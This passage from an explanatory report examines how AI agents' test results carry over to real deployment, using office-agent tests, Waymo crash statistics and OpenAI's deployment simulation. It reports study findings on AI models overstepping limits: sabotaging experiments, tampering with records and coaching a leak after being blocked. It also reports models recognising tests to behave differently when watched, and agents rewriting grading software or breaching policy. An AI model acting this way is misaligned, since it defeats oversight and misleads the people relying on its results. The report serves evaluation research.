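The simulations Lynch and colleagues ran in summer 2026 include several such situations. In the laboratory scenario, Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, although it always told the team. It tampered with the founder's financial records in 2 of 20 runs.

In another scenario, Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to overstate a safety result. It first raised the matter internally, which was appropriate. After the company's leaders closed it and the software blocked the model's message to outsiders, Opus 4.5 gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a public-seeming question to researchers at other companies. None of the human characters had suggested contacting anyone outside the company.

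Lynch and colleagues ran a fixed version of this scenario 20 times on each of 13 models and found that direct leaks were rare. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked confidential information in three runs, six models did so in one run each, and the other six, including Opus 4.5, never did. These counts exclude cases where a model coached a person to leak, because the researchers had no reliable way to score them automatically. A tester who saw only the zero for Opus 4.5 would therefore miss the coaching that made the case worth reporting.

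Lynch and colleagues developed several of the scenarios on Opus 4.5, which makes its rates look worse than they would in a neutral sample, so these results don't measure how well Anthropic's newer training generalizes. They do show that a model with no record of blackmail can still defy its instructions elsewhere. In the laboratory and safety-result scenarios, the agent also seemed to be trying to prevent a wrong, so a test for self-serving misconduct would probably miss this defiance.

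### One record, several possible policies

Even if the developer can prove that the office agent never trained on anything like the office test, the agent might still work out that the office is invented. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains why test results alone cannot show whether this matters. In computer security, a side channel is an unintended leak of information. Here the tester leaks information to the agent through details such as the wording of a prompt or an inbox with no junk mail.

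Suppose one agent never forwards a confidential file to a stranger, while another forwards it whenever it is confident that nobody is testing it. If both recognise the office as a test, their logs will be the same, and the firm cannot tell which agent it has. To tell them apart, the firm needs results from a setting that the second agent believes is real.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far apart behaviour in tests and in deployment can be. Let *I* be the information that everything the agent sees carries about whether it is in a test, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Let *B* be the greatest loss that one action can cause. If tests and real use are equally common, the difference in average loss between them is at most

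*B* √(2*I*)

If the agent sees nothing that distinguishes a test from real work, *I* and the difference are both zero. With *I* = 0.005, the difference can be up to a tenth of *B*. If the agent can always tell the two apart, *I* is 0.69 and the formula gives an upper limit of 1.18*B*, which rules nothing out because no action can cause a loss greater than *B*.

The formula gives a reason to make tests realistic, but the firm can't use it to calculate a safety margin. Santos-Grueiro describes *I* as generally intractable for long records of interaction. The proof also requires that the same action cause the same loss in both settings. A duplicate dose in the hospital does more harm than a duplicate reminder in the office, so the harm can differ greatly even if the agent can't tell which setting it is in. The argument also assumes an agent that exploits every available cue, so it shows that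 such a difference is possible, not that it is likely.

### How well models recognise tests

Current models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The scores are AUROCs, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

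An agent that recognizes tests imperfectly could still hide misconduct by misbehaving only when it was almost certain that the work was real. If its estimates of how real a task seems are normally distributed, with the same spread for tests and real work, then with an AUROC of 0.89 it could misbehave in about 9% of real tasks while mistaking just one test in 1,000 for real work. With an AUROC of 0.76, it could misbehave in about 2% of real tasks at the same error rate. In either case, the firm would have a 37% chance of seeing no harm in a test of 1,000 office tasks.

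This calculation shows what recognition at that level would allow, but not whether any agent behaves this way. The benchmark doesn't show that either, because it measures an ability and not whether models use it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. Their reasoning assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

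Some of the apparent recognition may also come from irrelevant cues. In a separate experiment, six models judged how test-like transcripts of real use seemed, and which model had written the transcript explained 11% of the variation. All six judged Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites earlier research which found that tools for detecting awareness inside a model mostly tracked the prompt's format when their training data contrasted benchmark questions with ordinary chat. The firm therefore learns little about whether a model would recognize a realistic inbox as a test from whether it recognizes a multiple-choice exam as one.

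Testers often check whether models mention the test in their reasoning. Such mentions are usually rare. In an experiment on how models respond to stated preferences, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports mention rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test in 11.0% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. A drop in unprompted mentions is therefore not enough to show that a model is less aware of being tested.

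To study how a model can recognize a test without saying so, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, and not to discuss the test in its reasoning. In one set of runs, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam, 14.8% of answers to real users' messages and 0.2% of runs in blackmail-style workplace simulations. The model apparently relied on obvious cues, such as exam questions. The sign is an imperfect label, though, since in 13.5% of the workplace runs the original model had written that it suspected an evaluation.

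Donnelly and colleagues then tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, but none reliably predicted when the sign would appear, even in this fairly easy case. Failing to find the cue inside a model also wouldn't be strong evidence that the model wasn't using it. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, a model agreed with a false claim when the user was a flat-earther, and training gradually discouraged it from keeping track of who the user was. Once training pressure reached about half the level needed to stop the model from agreeing, a separate classifier could no longer read the user's identity from the model's internal state.

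### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise. The experiments that bear on this have mixed results.

Some experiments that altered a model's awareness of being tested found a clear effect on its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and the model may have learned to behave well in them partly by learning to recognise them. Its good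 score may therefore reflect both training and test recognition, which are hard to separate. The rise in blackmail may also have occurred because the suppression disturbed something else in the model.

Other experiments found little effect from test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which open models' stated awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on their benchmark performance. In the laboratory scenario, 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs included a statement that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is not a clear difference.

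The same review describes researchers who trained models on documents about how people design evaluations. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test. A developer could cause this by accident, because published papers about safety tests can easily end up in training data. Removing the test questions from that data would not prevent this effect.

The firm can't use the rate at which an agent recognizes tests to correct its measured failure rate. If an agent suspects it is being tested in 30% of office tasks, its true failure rate could be the same as the measured one, slightly higher or much higher. To find out, the firm would have to vary the agent's suspicion and measure how its failure rate changes.

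### When the test reaches the real world

An agent that recognises a test could also behave worse, since it may think that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which agents under test acted on real organisations' systems because the testers had not properly separated the test from the outside world.

Such cases undermine the excuse that an agent was only playing along with a fictional scenario. The agent's beliefs may help explain its action, but the harm depends on whether the system it acts on is real. A hospital's agent could make the opposite mistake and take a real order for part of an exercise. The firm should therefore count a harmful action in the simulated office as a failure, even if the log shows that the agent thought the office was invented.

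However, not every such case is a sign of how agents behave in everyday work. If an agent is told to attack a practice target in a test, it is following instructions when it does so. The agent fails if it goes beyond the permitted targets or doesn't stop to check whether something is a target. These failures also matter for an office agent, because it too has limits on what it may access or change.

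A test score can also be wrong if the simulation is poorly separated from outside systems. A grader who inspects only the simulated office at the end will miss damage elsewhere. Before using its 1,000 results, the firm would need to know whether any message could have left the simulation and whether the logs would have recorded it.

### What the logs show

The simplest shortcut is to find the answers. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that were supposed to research questions on the web and instead found the benchmark's data in a public repository. Some programming agents found a later version of the code that already contained the fix. Others changed the grading software so it would report success.

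These shortcuts inflate capability scores, but they also matter for safety. An agent that changes the software that grades it has done something few employers would tolerate, but a grader who looks only at the outcome records it as a success.

An agent can also complete a task while breaking the rules it was given. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues (2025) of web agents that managed software projects and online shops under a written policy. Nearly 40% of the tasks the agents completed successfully involved a breach of that policy. At that rate, an agent with a 50% success rate would complete only about 30% of its tasks within the rules. The policy required agents, for example, to get the user's input before certain steps, and a shop's final database does not show whether they did.

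Kirgis and colleagues analyzed 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. They counted a model as reliable on a task only if it succeeded in all five attempts. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

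The score rose from 20.8% on 50 tasks to 40.0% on 25, but each figure amounts to about ten tasks passed, so the agents had almost never passed the faulty tasks that were removed. This is to be expected if those tasks had wrong answers. But the researchers had started their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks would raise the average even if some were merely difficult. They also checked each task manually, which makes this less of a worry, though researchers at Amazon who reviewed the tasks separately disagreed with them about 9 of the 50.

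The logs also showed a difference in safety that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar reliability scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Real customers may push harder and more often than the simulated ones did, so an airline that chose between the two models on their scores could later lose money on such concessions.

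### Checks to run before relying on a score

**Held-out domains.** The firm should set aside some environments before training starts, preferably ones that a different team built. It should not use them to choose between versions of the agent, since that choice would fit the agent to them. An environment that has influenced a training decision can still help with development but no longer provides an independent check. The firm also needs to ask the company that made the underlying model which kinds of scenario it used in training. Kutasov and colleagues disclosed this for Anthropic's models. Without that information, Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate would look as reassuring as Opus 4.5's.

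The held-out environments should test for the same kind of harm as the original. If the agent leaks information in 1% of familiar office tasks and 10% of tasks at an invented travel agency, the 10% figure is the better starting estimate for how often it would leak information in a hospital. If the two rates are similar, it is less likely that the agent did well on the office tasks because it was trained on similar ones, though two simulated businesses may still share many cues.

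The firm can check whether recognizing a test affects the agent's score by running each task in two versions that differ only in how real they seem. One version might have an inbox full of old newsletters and half-finished conversations, and the other only the messages that the task needs. The firm could also tell the agent that it is in a test, that it is not, or nothing at all. Such statements can strongly affect recognition. When Donnelly and colleagues told their model that it was in an evaluation, the section sign appeared in 62.1% of its answers to real users' messages, compared with 14.8% otherwise.

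A difference in misconduct between the versions is evidence that the score depends on recognition. A lack of difference is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised both as tests. Asking the model to sort the simulated tasks from a sample of real ones can help show whether it did. The real sample should come from the same model where possible, so that the model cannot sort by writing style. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its safety results. OpenAI has gone further and built tests from real conversations, with a new model writing the reply.

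Comparing rare failures between versions takes many runs. The firm would need about 770 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misconduct from 1% to 3%, so a more common behavior is again easier to measure.

Someone should read the logs of successful runs as well as failures, since a successful run may involve a shortcut or a broken rule. Kirgis and colleagues advise testers to decide first what they are looking for, because this determines which errors they can tolerate. When the target is a rare and serious act, such as deleting a database, missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, and people can check the few alarms by hand. To estimate how common a behaviour is, testers need low rates of both errors.

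A language model can do much of the reading, but people have to check its work. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty airline tasks but also flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged 9. A model's labels may also be biased by their consequences, as with the judges that gave wrong labels that protected a model's refusals. Lynch and colleagues found the same bias in some models that labelled a simulation they had just run. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and GPT-5.4 in none. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence of the label, there were no wrong labels in 30 runs.

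The firm should therefore use readers from more than one developer, avoid telling them what their labels are for, and compare a sample of their labels with labels that people assigned without seeing them. The most informative sample for the hospital would come from office tasks in which the agent had private information and a reason to share it. If the firm can supply only the final results of its 1,000 tasks, the hospital cannot tell how many the agent completed within the rules.

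## Carrying a measured failure rate over to a new setting

After dealing with shortcuts and faulty tasks, the software firm has a failure rate for a simulated office, but the hospital needs one for its wards. The simplest way to estimate it is reweighting, which averages the agent's failure rates for different kinds of task, weighting each by that kind's share of the hospital's work.

### The formula and its two assumptions

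Suppose the hospital will give the agent *N* tasks, and a share *q*<sub>k</sub> of them will be of kind *k*. If the agent fails in a fraction *r*<sub>k</sub> of the tasks of that kind, it will fail *N* × *q*<sub>k</sub> × *r*<sub>k</sub> times on them. To get the overall rate, we add up the failures for all the kinds and divide by *N*:

target failure rate = *q*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

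So far this is only arithmetic, and it holds however the tester sorts the tasks. But it uses the agent's failure rates in the hospital, which nobody has measured, so the tester substitutes the rates from the testbed. This assumes that the testbed included every kind of task the hospital will produce, and that the agent fails at each kind as often in the hospital as it did in the testbed.

Suppose an agent fails on 0.2% of reversible actions, such as drafting a message, and on 2% of irreversible ones, such as sending a payment. In an office where 90% of actions are reversible, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.38%. In a setting with equal numbers of each, the rate is 1.1%. Using the office rate there would underestimate failures by a factor of nearly three.

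Suppose the second assumption fails and the 2% rate doubles to 4% in the target setting, perhaps because the software there gives the agent less of the information it needs. With equal numbers of each action, the true overall rate is 2.1%, almost twice the reweighted figure. With the 90/10 mix, it is 0.58% instead of 0.38%. This error is smaller because the action whose rate doubled makes up only 10% of the mix.

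A tester rarely knows how much a rate will change, but can calculate how much it could change before the claim became false. If the hospital can accept failures in 1.5% of actions and expects a 50/50 mix, the rate for irreversible actions could rise to 2.8%, or 1.4 times the measured rate, before the agent exceeded the limit. The hospital can then consider whether an increase of that size is plausible.

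When the target includes a kind of task that the testbed lacked, the formula gives only a range. If dosing makes up 5% of the hospital's tasks and the rest divide equally between the two tested kinds, the tested kinds contribute about 1 percentage point to the overall failure rate and dosing contributes between 0 and 5. The overall rate is therefore between about 1% and 6%, and only tests of dosing can narrow this range.

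Reweighting also shows that a clean record may be weak evidence about a setting with a different mix of tasks. Suppose that 100 of the firm's 1,000 clean office tasks involved an irreversible action. An agent that never fails at reversible actions but fails at 3% of irreversible ones would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 1,000 tasks without a failure. In a setting where half the tasks involve an irreversible action, it would fail in 1.5% of tasks, five times the 0.3% limit that the 1,000 tasks seemed to establish.

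The tester has to judge how finely to sort the tasks. "Irreversible" covers both sending a slightly rude email and wiping a database, so the group's average failure rate would be wrong for a target with more databases. Narrower kinds make the second assumption more believable but leave fewer tests of each. If the tester knows the target's mix of tasks beforehand, it helps to run extra tests of the kinds that will have the most weight.

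### When the substitution is legitimate

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out general conditions for this kind of substitution, which they call transportability. In one of their examples, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, they can average the effects measured in each Los Angeles age group, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population. This is the reweighting formula with age groups as the kinds.

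The method begins with a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Researchers then mark every variable that may work differently in the two settings. Reweighting by a set of variables is valid if none of the marked differences can affect the outcome once those variables are held fixed.

Sorting the office agent's tasks by reversibility accounts for a difference in the mix of actions, but not for differences that directly affect how often the agent fails. For example, ordering software might hide a warning that the office software would have displayed. The framing of the agent's role may be another such difference, as the gap between the journal and grant scenarios suggested.

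The diagram can also show that a sensible-looking way of sorting conversations is wrong. For example, a tester might sort them by whether the customer became angry, since angry customers may provoke more mistakes. The agent's own behaviour affects how many customers get angry, so the target's current share of angry customers, which reflects how its human staff behave, would be the wrong weight for the agent.

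Pearl and Bareinboim's conditions are exact, but they depend on a diagram that someone has to draw, and the testbed's results can't show whether that diagram omits a difference between the settings. The theory therefore doesn't resolve the extrapolator's circle that Steel describes. However, testers who use it must state which differences they assume to be harmless, so someone who knows the hospital can disagree.

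### Human crash rates on Waymo's streets

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reweights human drivers' crash rate to match the places where its own cars drive, so that it can compare that rate with its cars' rate.

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because, by a national estimate, people never report 32% of them to the police. Some parts of a city have more crashes than others, so it then weights the benchmark towards the parts where its cars drive most.

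On these figures, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%. These counts include crashes that were not the car's fault. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only part of the 82% reduction. If we remove it by multiplying the human rate by 0.68, that rate falls to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%.

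The overall benchmark is an example of the formula. If we multiply each city's human crash rate by that city's share of Waymo's miles and add the results, we get 3.77.

People in a city that has no driverless cars yet would want to know whether to expect the same crash rate Waymo has elsewhere or the same percentage reduction relative to human drivers. The last two columns of the table show each city's rate as predicted from the other four cities. The first prediction assumes that Waymo's crash rate is the same everywhere, and the second assumes that its percentage reduction is. All rates are injury crashes per million miles.

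| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Predicted from the others' crash rate | Predicted from the others' reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% | 0.67 | 1.81 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
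| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The crash rate gives the better prediction in every city except Austin. Human benchmarks differ between cities by a factor of 3.4 and Waymo's rates by only about 1.7, so a percentage reduction depends as much on a city's human drivers as on Waymo's cars. The evidence is weak in some cities. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo had only about seven injury crashes, which is consistent with either prediction. Waymo also chose all five cities, so the stability of its rate across them is little evidence that the rate would hold in a city with heavy snow.

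### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's figure. The analysis is independent, but it relies on mileage that Waymo published and on crash reports that operators file with NHTSA.

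The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found crash rates that were lower than those of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little because it is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's average human rate of about 4.1 crashes per million miles, human drivers would have roughly two crashes over that distance.

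San Francisco is more puzzling because it was Waymo's best city in the company's own comparison of injury crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) notes that the smaller reduction may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. If so, how a city records crashes can affect an apparent safety advantage more than differences between two cities' roads do.

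Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection. Critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ordinary fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than the newest ones. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the gap, although Waymo helped produce this study too.

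Empty cars may be a bigger problem for comparisons of injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless vehicles from all operators with a national sample of human crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless vehicle had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. This does not explain why Waymo's cars crash less often, since it concerns only how often a crash hurts someone. But a company that moved to a city where its cars were fuller could have more injury crashes even if the cars drove as before.

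The same comparison suggests that some of a fleet's remaining crashes depend on other drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Waymo's own figures show a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only a 48% reduction in rear-end crashes. The same software could therefore have a higher crash rate in a city where people follow too closely.

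The first assumption fails for freeways. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, and *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, on the Arizona news site Tucson.com, reports that the company suspended freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Reweighting the surface-street miles, however many there are, cannot produce a crash rate for freeway construction sites.

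### Combining a new city's record with older ones

Soon after Waymo opens in a new city, it has some local miles but too few to give a reliable crash rate, especially for rare crashes. Insurers often face the same problem with new customers. Their usual solution, credibility weighting, takes an average of the local rate and the rate for everyone:

estimate = *Z* × local rate + (1 − *Z*) × overall rate

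The weight *Z* is *w* / (*w* + *K*), where *w* is the number of local miles and *K* is the random variation in a city's results divided by the variation between cities' true rates. If true rates differ greatly between cities, *K* is small and a city's own record dominates after relatively few miles. More chance variation in the results raises *K*, so the local record counts for less.

In a June 2026 preprint, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang applied this to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over about 116 million miles. The counts include minor contacts, so the overall rate of 5.59 per million miles is not comparable with the injury rates above. The published weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles, which is how far the cars must drive in a city before its own record counts for half of the estimate. Phoenix,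 with 47 million miles, had a weight of 0.46, and its estimate rose from 2.90 to 4.37. Austin, with 7 million miles, had a weight of 0.12, and its estimate fell from 10.15 to 6.12.

The weighted estimate for Austin may be too low. If crashes were independent and the rate constant, Austin's 74 crashes would put its true rate between about 8 and 13 per million miles. The weighted estimate is below that range because Jang allows for much more random variation, based on how results within each city differed between software versions and quarters. An insurer that covers many cities can accept an error in one of them if the errors balance out. In a safety claim about Austin, however, the adjustment makes a bad local record look more ordinary, so anyone making the claim should also report the local rate.

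Jang also built a more elaborate model that predicts a new city's crash rate by giving the most weight to data from cities with similar road layouts, populations and past crashes. Boston resembles San Francisco, for example, and Denver resembles Austin. The model's median predictions were 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston. The 95% interval for Miami ran from 0.05 to 11.

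These medians are surprisingly low, since even Phoenix, which had the lowest rate of the four existing cities, was at 2.90. This appears to be because the preprint's formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version. The version involved in about 99% of the crashes had an estimated effect of e<sup>1.81</sup>, or about six times the baseline. Including this factor would raise the medians to between about 4 and 7, in line with the existing cities. An insurer that relied on the published medians would probably charge far too little.

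The preprint's test of its own models is more useful. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A model that assumed the same rate everywhere did much worse than models that let the rate vary by city, which is direct evidence against the second assumption. Accounting for how similar the cities are did not clearly improve predictions over treating them as interchangeable. Jang's simulations suggest that the benefit, if there is one, would take about 12 cities to detect.

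Driving software can also fail abruptly in a new place. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a driving program on recordings from Boston and tested it in simulated traffic in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in 42% of scenarios. After practising in a simulator based on Singapore's map, it succeeded in more than 90%, without seeing any recordings of local drivers. This was a research program in nine-second scenarios, so the figures don't describe commercial cars. But turning at a junction is nominally the same task in both cities, and changing the proportion of turns in the Boston results would not have revealed the failures in Singapore.

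### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Chatbot developers can sometimes avoid sorting tasks into kinds. Users' past conversations contain each kind of request in roughly the right proportion, so a random sample of them is already weighted.

OpenAI used this idea to predict how its models would behave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method, deployment simulation. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then checks the replies for misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool or producing forbidden sexual content. The share of replies containing misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers run the same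 checks on real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although those predictions used a method they had changed after the model's release. They made the predictions for the earlier releases in retrospect.

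The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the usual test did so in 7 (54%). All 13 cases concern forbidden content, because the usual test covers only that. When the other kinds of misbehaviour are included, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases with a change that large.

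With so few cases, the 95% interval for 12 out of 13 extends from about 64% to nearly 100%. Also, nobody knows before a release which categories will change by a factor of 1.5, so a developer cannot tell whether a new forecast belongs to the group in which the method did well.

Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, deployment simulation's average score was no better than that of a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model (*p* = 0.66). Deployment simulation was more accurate in 11 categories and less accurate in 9. This is partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories, so the simpler forecast was already close there. Rates did change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and deployment simulation had the smaller error in 8 of those. A forecast of no change is also useless for finding out whether something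 has become worse, which is the question that matters most before a release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 6.7. But some errors were far larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

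To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Because the users' requests then came from the right period, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did come from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In the reweighting formula, getting the mix slightly wrong mattered less than measuring the failure rates under conditions that differed from real use. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed.

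Models are also less likely to recognise a test made of realistic conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the conventional tests. However, OpenAI says deployment simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

The forecasts also apply only to users similar to those studied. The study left out business customers, software developers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. A hospital that wants to use one of these models to order medicines therefore can't simply adopt the forecasts. It could use the same method if it had records of comparable work, such as requests doctors sent to an earlier assistant.

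Outsiders can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. Predictions from the public data about which of two models would misbehave less were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good enough for a rough check on a company's claims, but not for a precise rate. The comparison covered only chat, and nobody has shown that the method works for agents.

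### Why tools are harder to replay

The next reply in a chat depends mostly on the text so far. An agent's next action may also depend on files, websites and other people's work, all of which may have changed since the original conversation. An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and if it takes an action that its predecessor didn't, the old records won't contain the result. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems would solve this, but the model could cause the harm that the developers are trying to predict.

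OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of employees using a coding agent. They gave the inventing model the original conversation, a copy of the code at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some online services. They showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The third model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the inventing model had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, so the third model could no longer tell them apart.

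This is encouraging, but convincing results can still be wrong. An invented laboratory value, for example, might look normal when the patient's real value was dangerous. Reproducing the real rate of misbehaviour therefore matters more than producing convincing results. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past work, the rates were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error. The office agent's firm could run the same check in its simulated office before predicting anything about the hospital.

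### Habits an agent brings with it

All of these methods assume that the agent used in the target setting is the same one the tester measured. Some agents now keep notes, rewrite their own instructions or create tools as they work. This can make them more useful, but it can also change their failure rates without anyone altering the underlying model.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, tested this with a simulated personal assistant that had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records, finances and other files. In each of 48 sequences, the agent first did ordinary tasks and could learn from feedback by updating its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched off updates and gave it new tasks in which habits from the earlier tasks might be unsafe. A second copy of the agent, which had never updated itself, did the same tasks for comparison.

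One agent created a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. In other cases, an agent combined information from several parts of the user's life for one task, then made this a rule for all future tasks. Such a rule helps when the assistant prepares for a medical appointment, which may require the calendar, an email and an insurance record, but it is harmful if the next request comes from the user's employer.

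In the main results, agents that had updated themselves behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests (44%), and the unchanged copies never did. This contrast is exaggerated because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the updated one would fail. A fairer comparison includes every version they tried during the search, where the updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones in 833 (24%). These versions also came from a search for failures, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often an assistant would misbehave in ordinary use.

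In 514 cases only the updated agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did, so learning, or chance, seems to have also prevented some failures. The updated agents completed more tasks in the main tests, 47% compared with 36%, so a firm that looked only at the quality of the work would have seen an improvement.

These results violate the second assumption, and sorting tasks better can't fix the problem. Two copies of the agent may fail at different rates on the same new task because of what each did before. The software firm's agent might learn to fill in missing account details from the last invoice to avoid asking people questions. At the hospital, the same habit may lead it to fill in a missing weight from a patient's last visit, which could have been years ago, when the patient was a child.

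The firm could deliver the agent without its office notes and tools, but then its office record would describe a different agent from the one the hospital receives. If the agent keeps the notes and tools, the firm should test it with them on invented patients. If the agent can keep learning in the hospital, the test results describe only how it behaves on its first day there, and the hospital would need to repeat the tests as the agent's behavior changes.

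## Allowing for higher stakes

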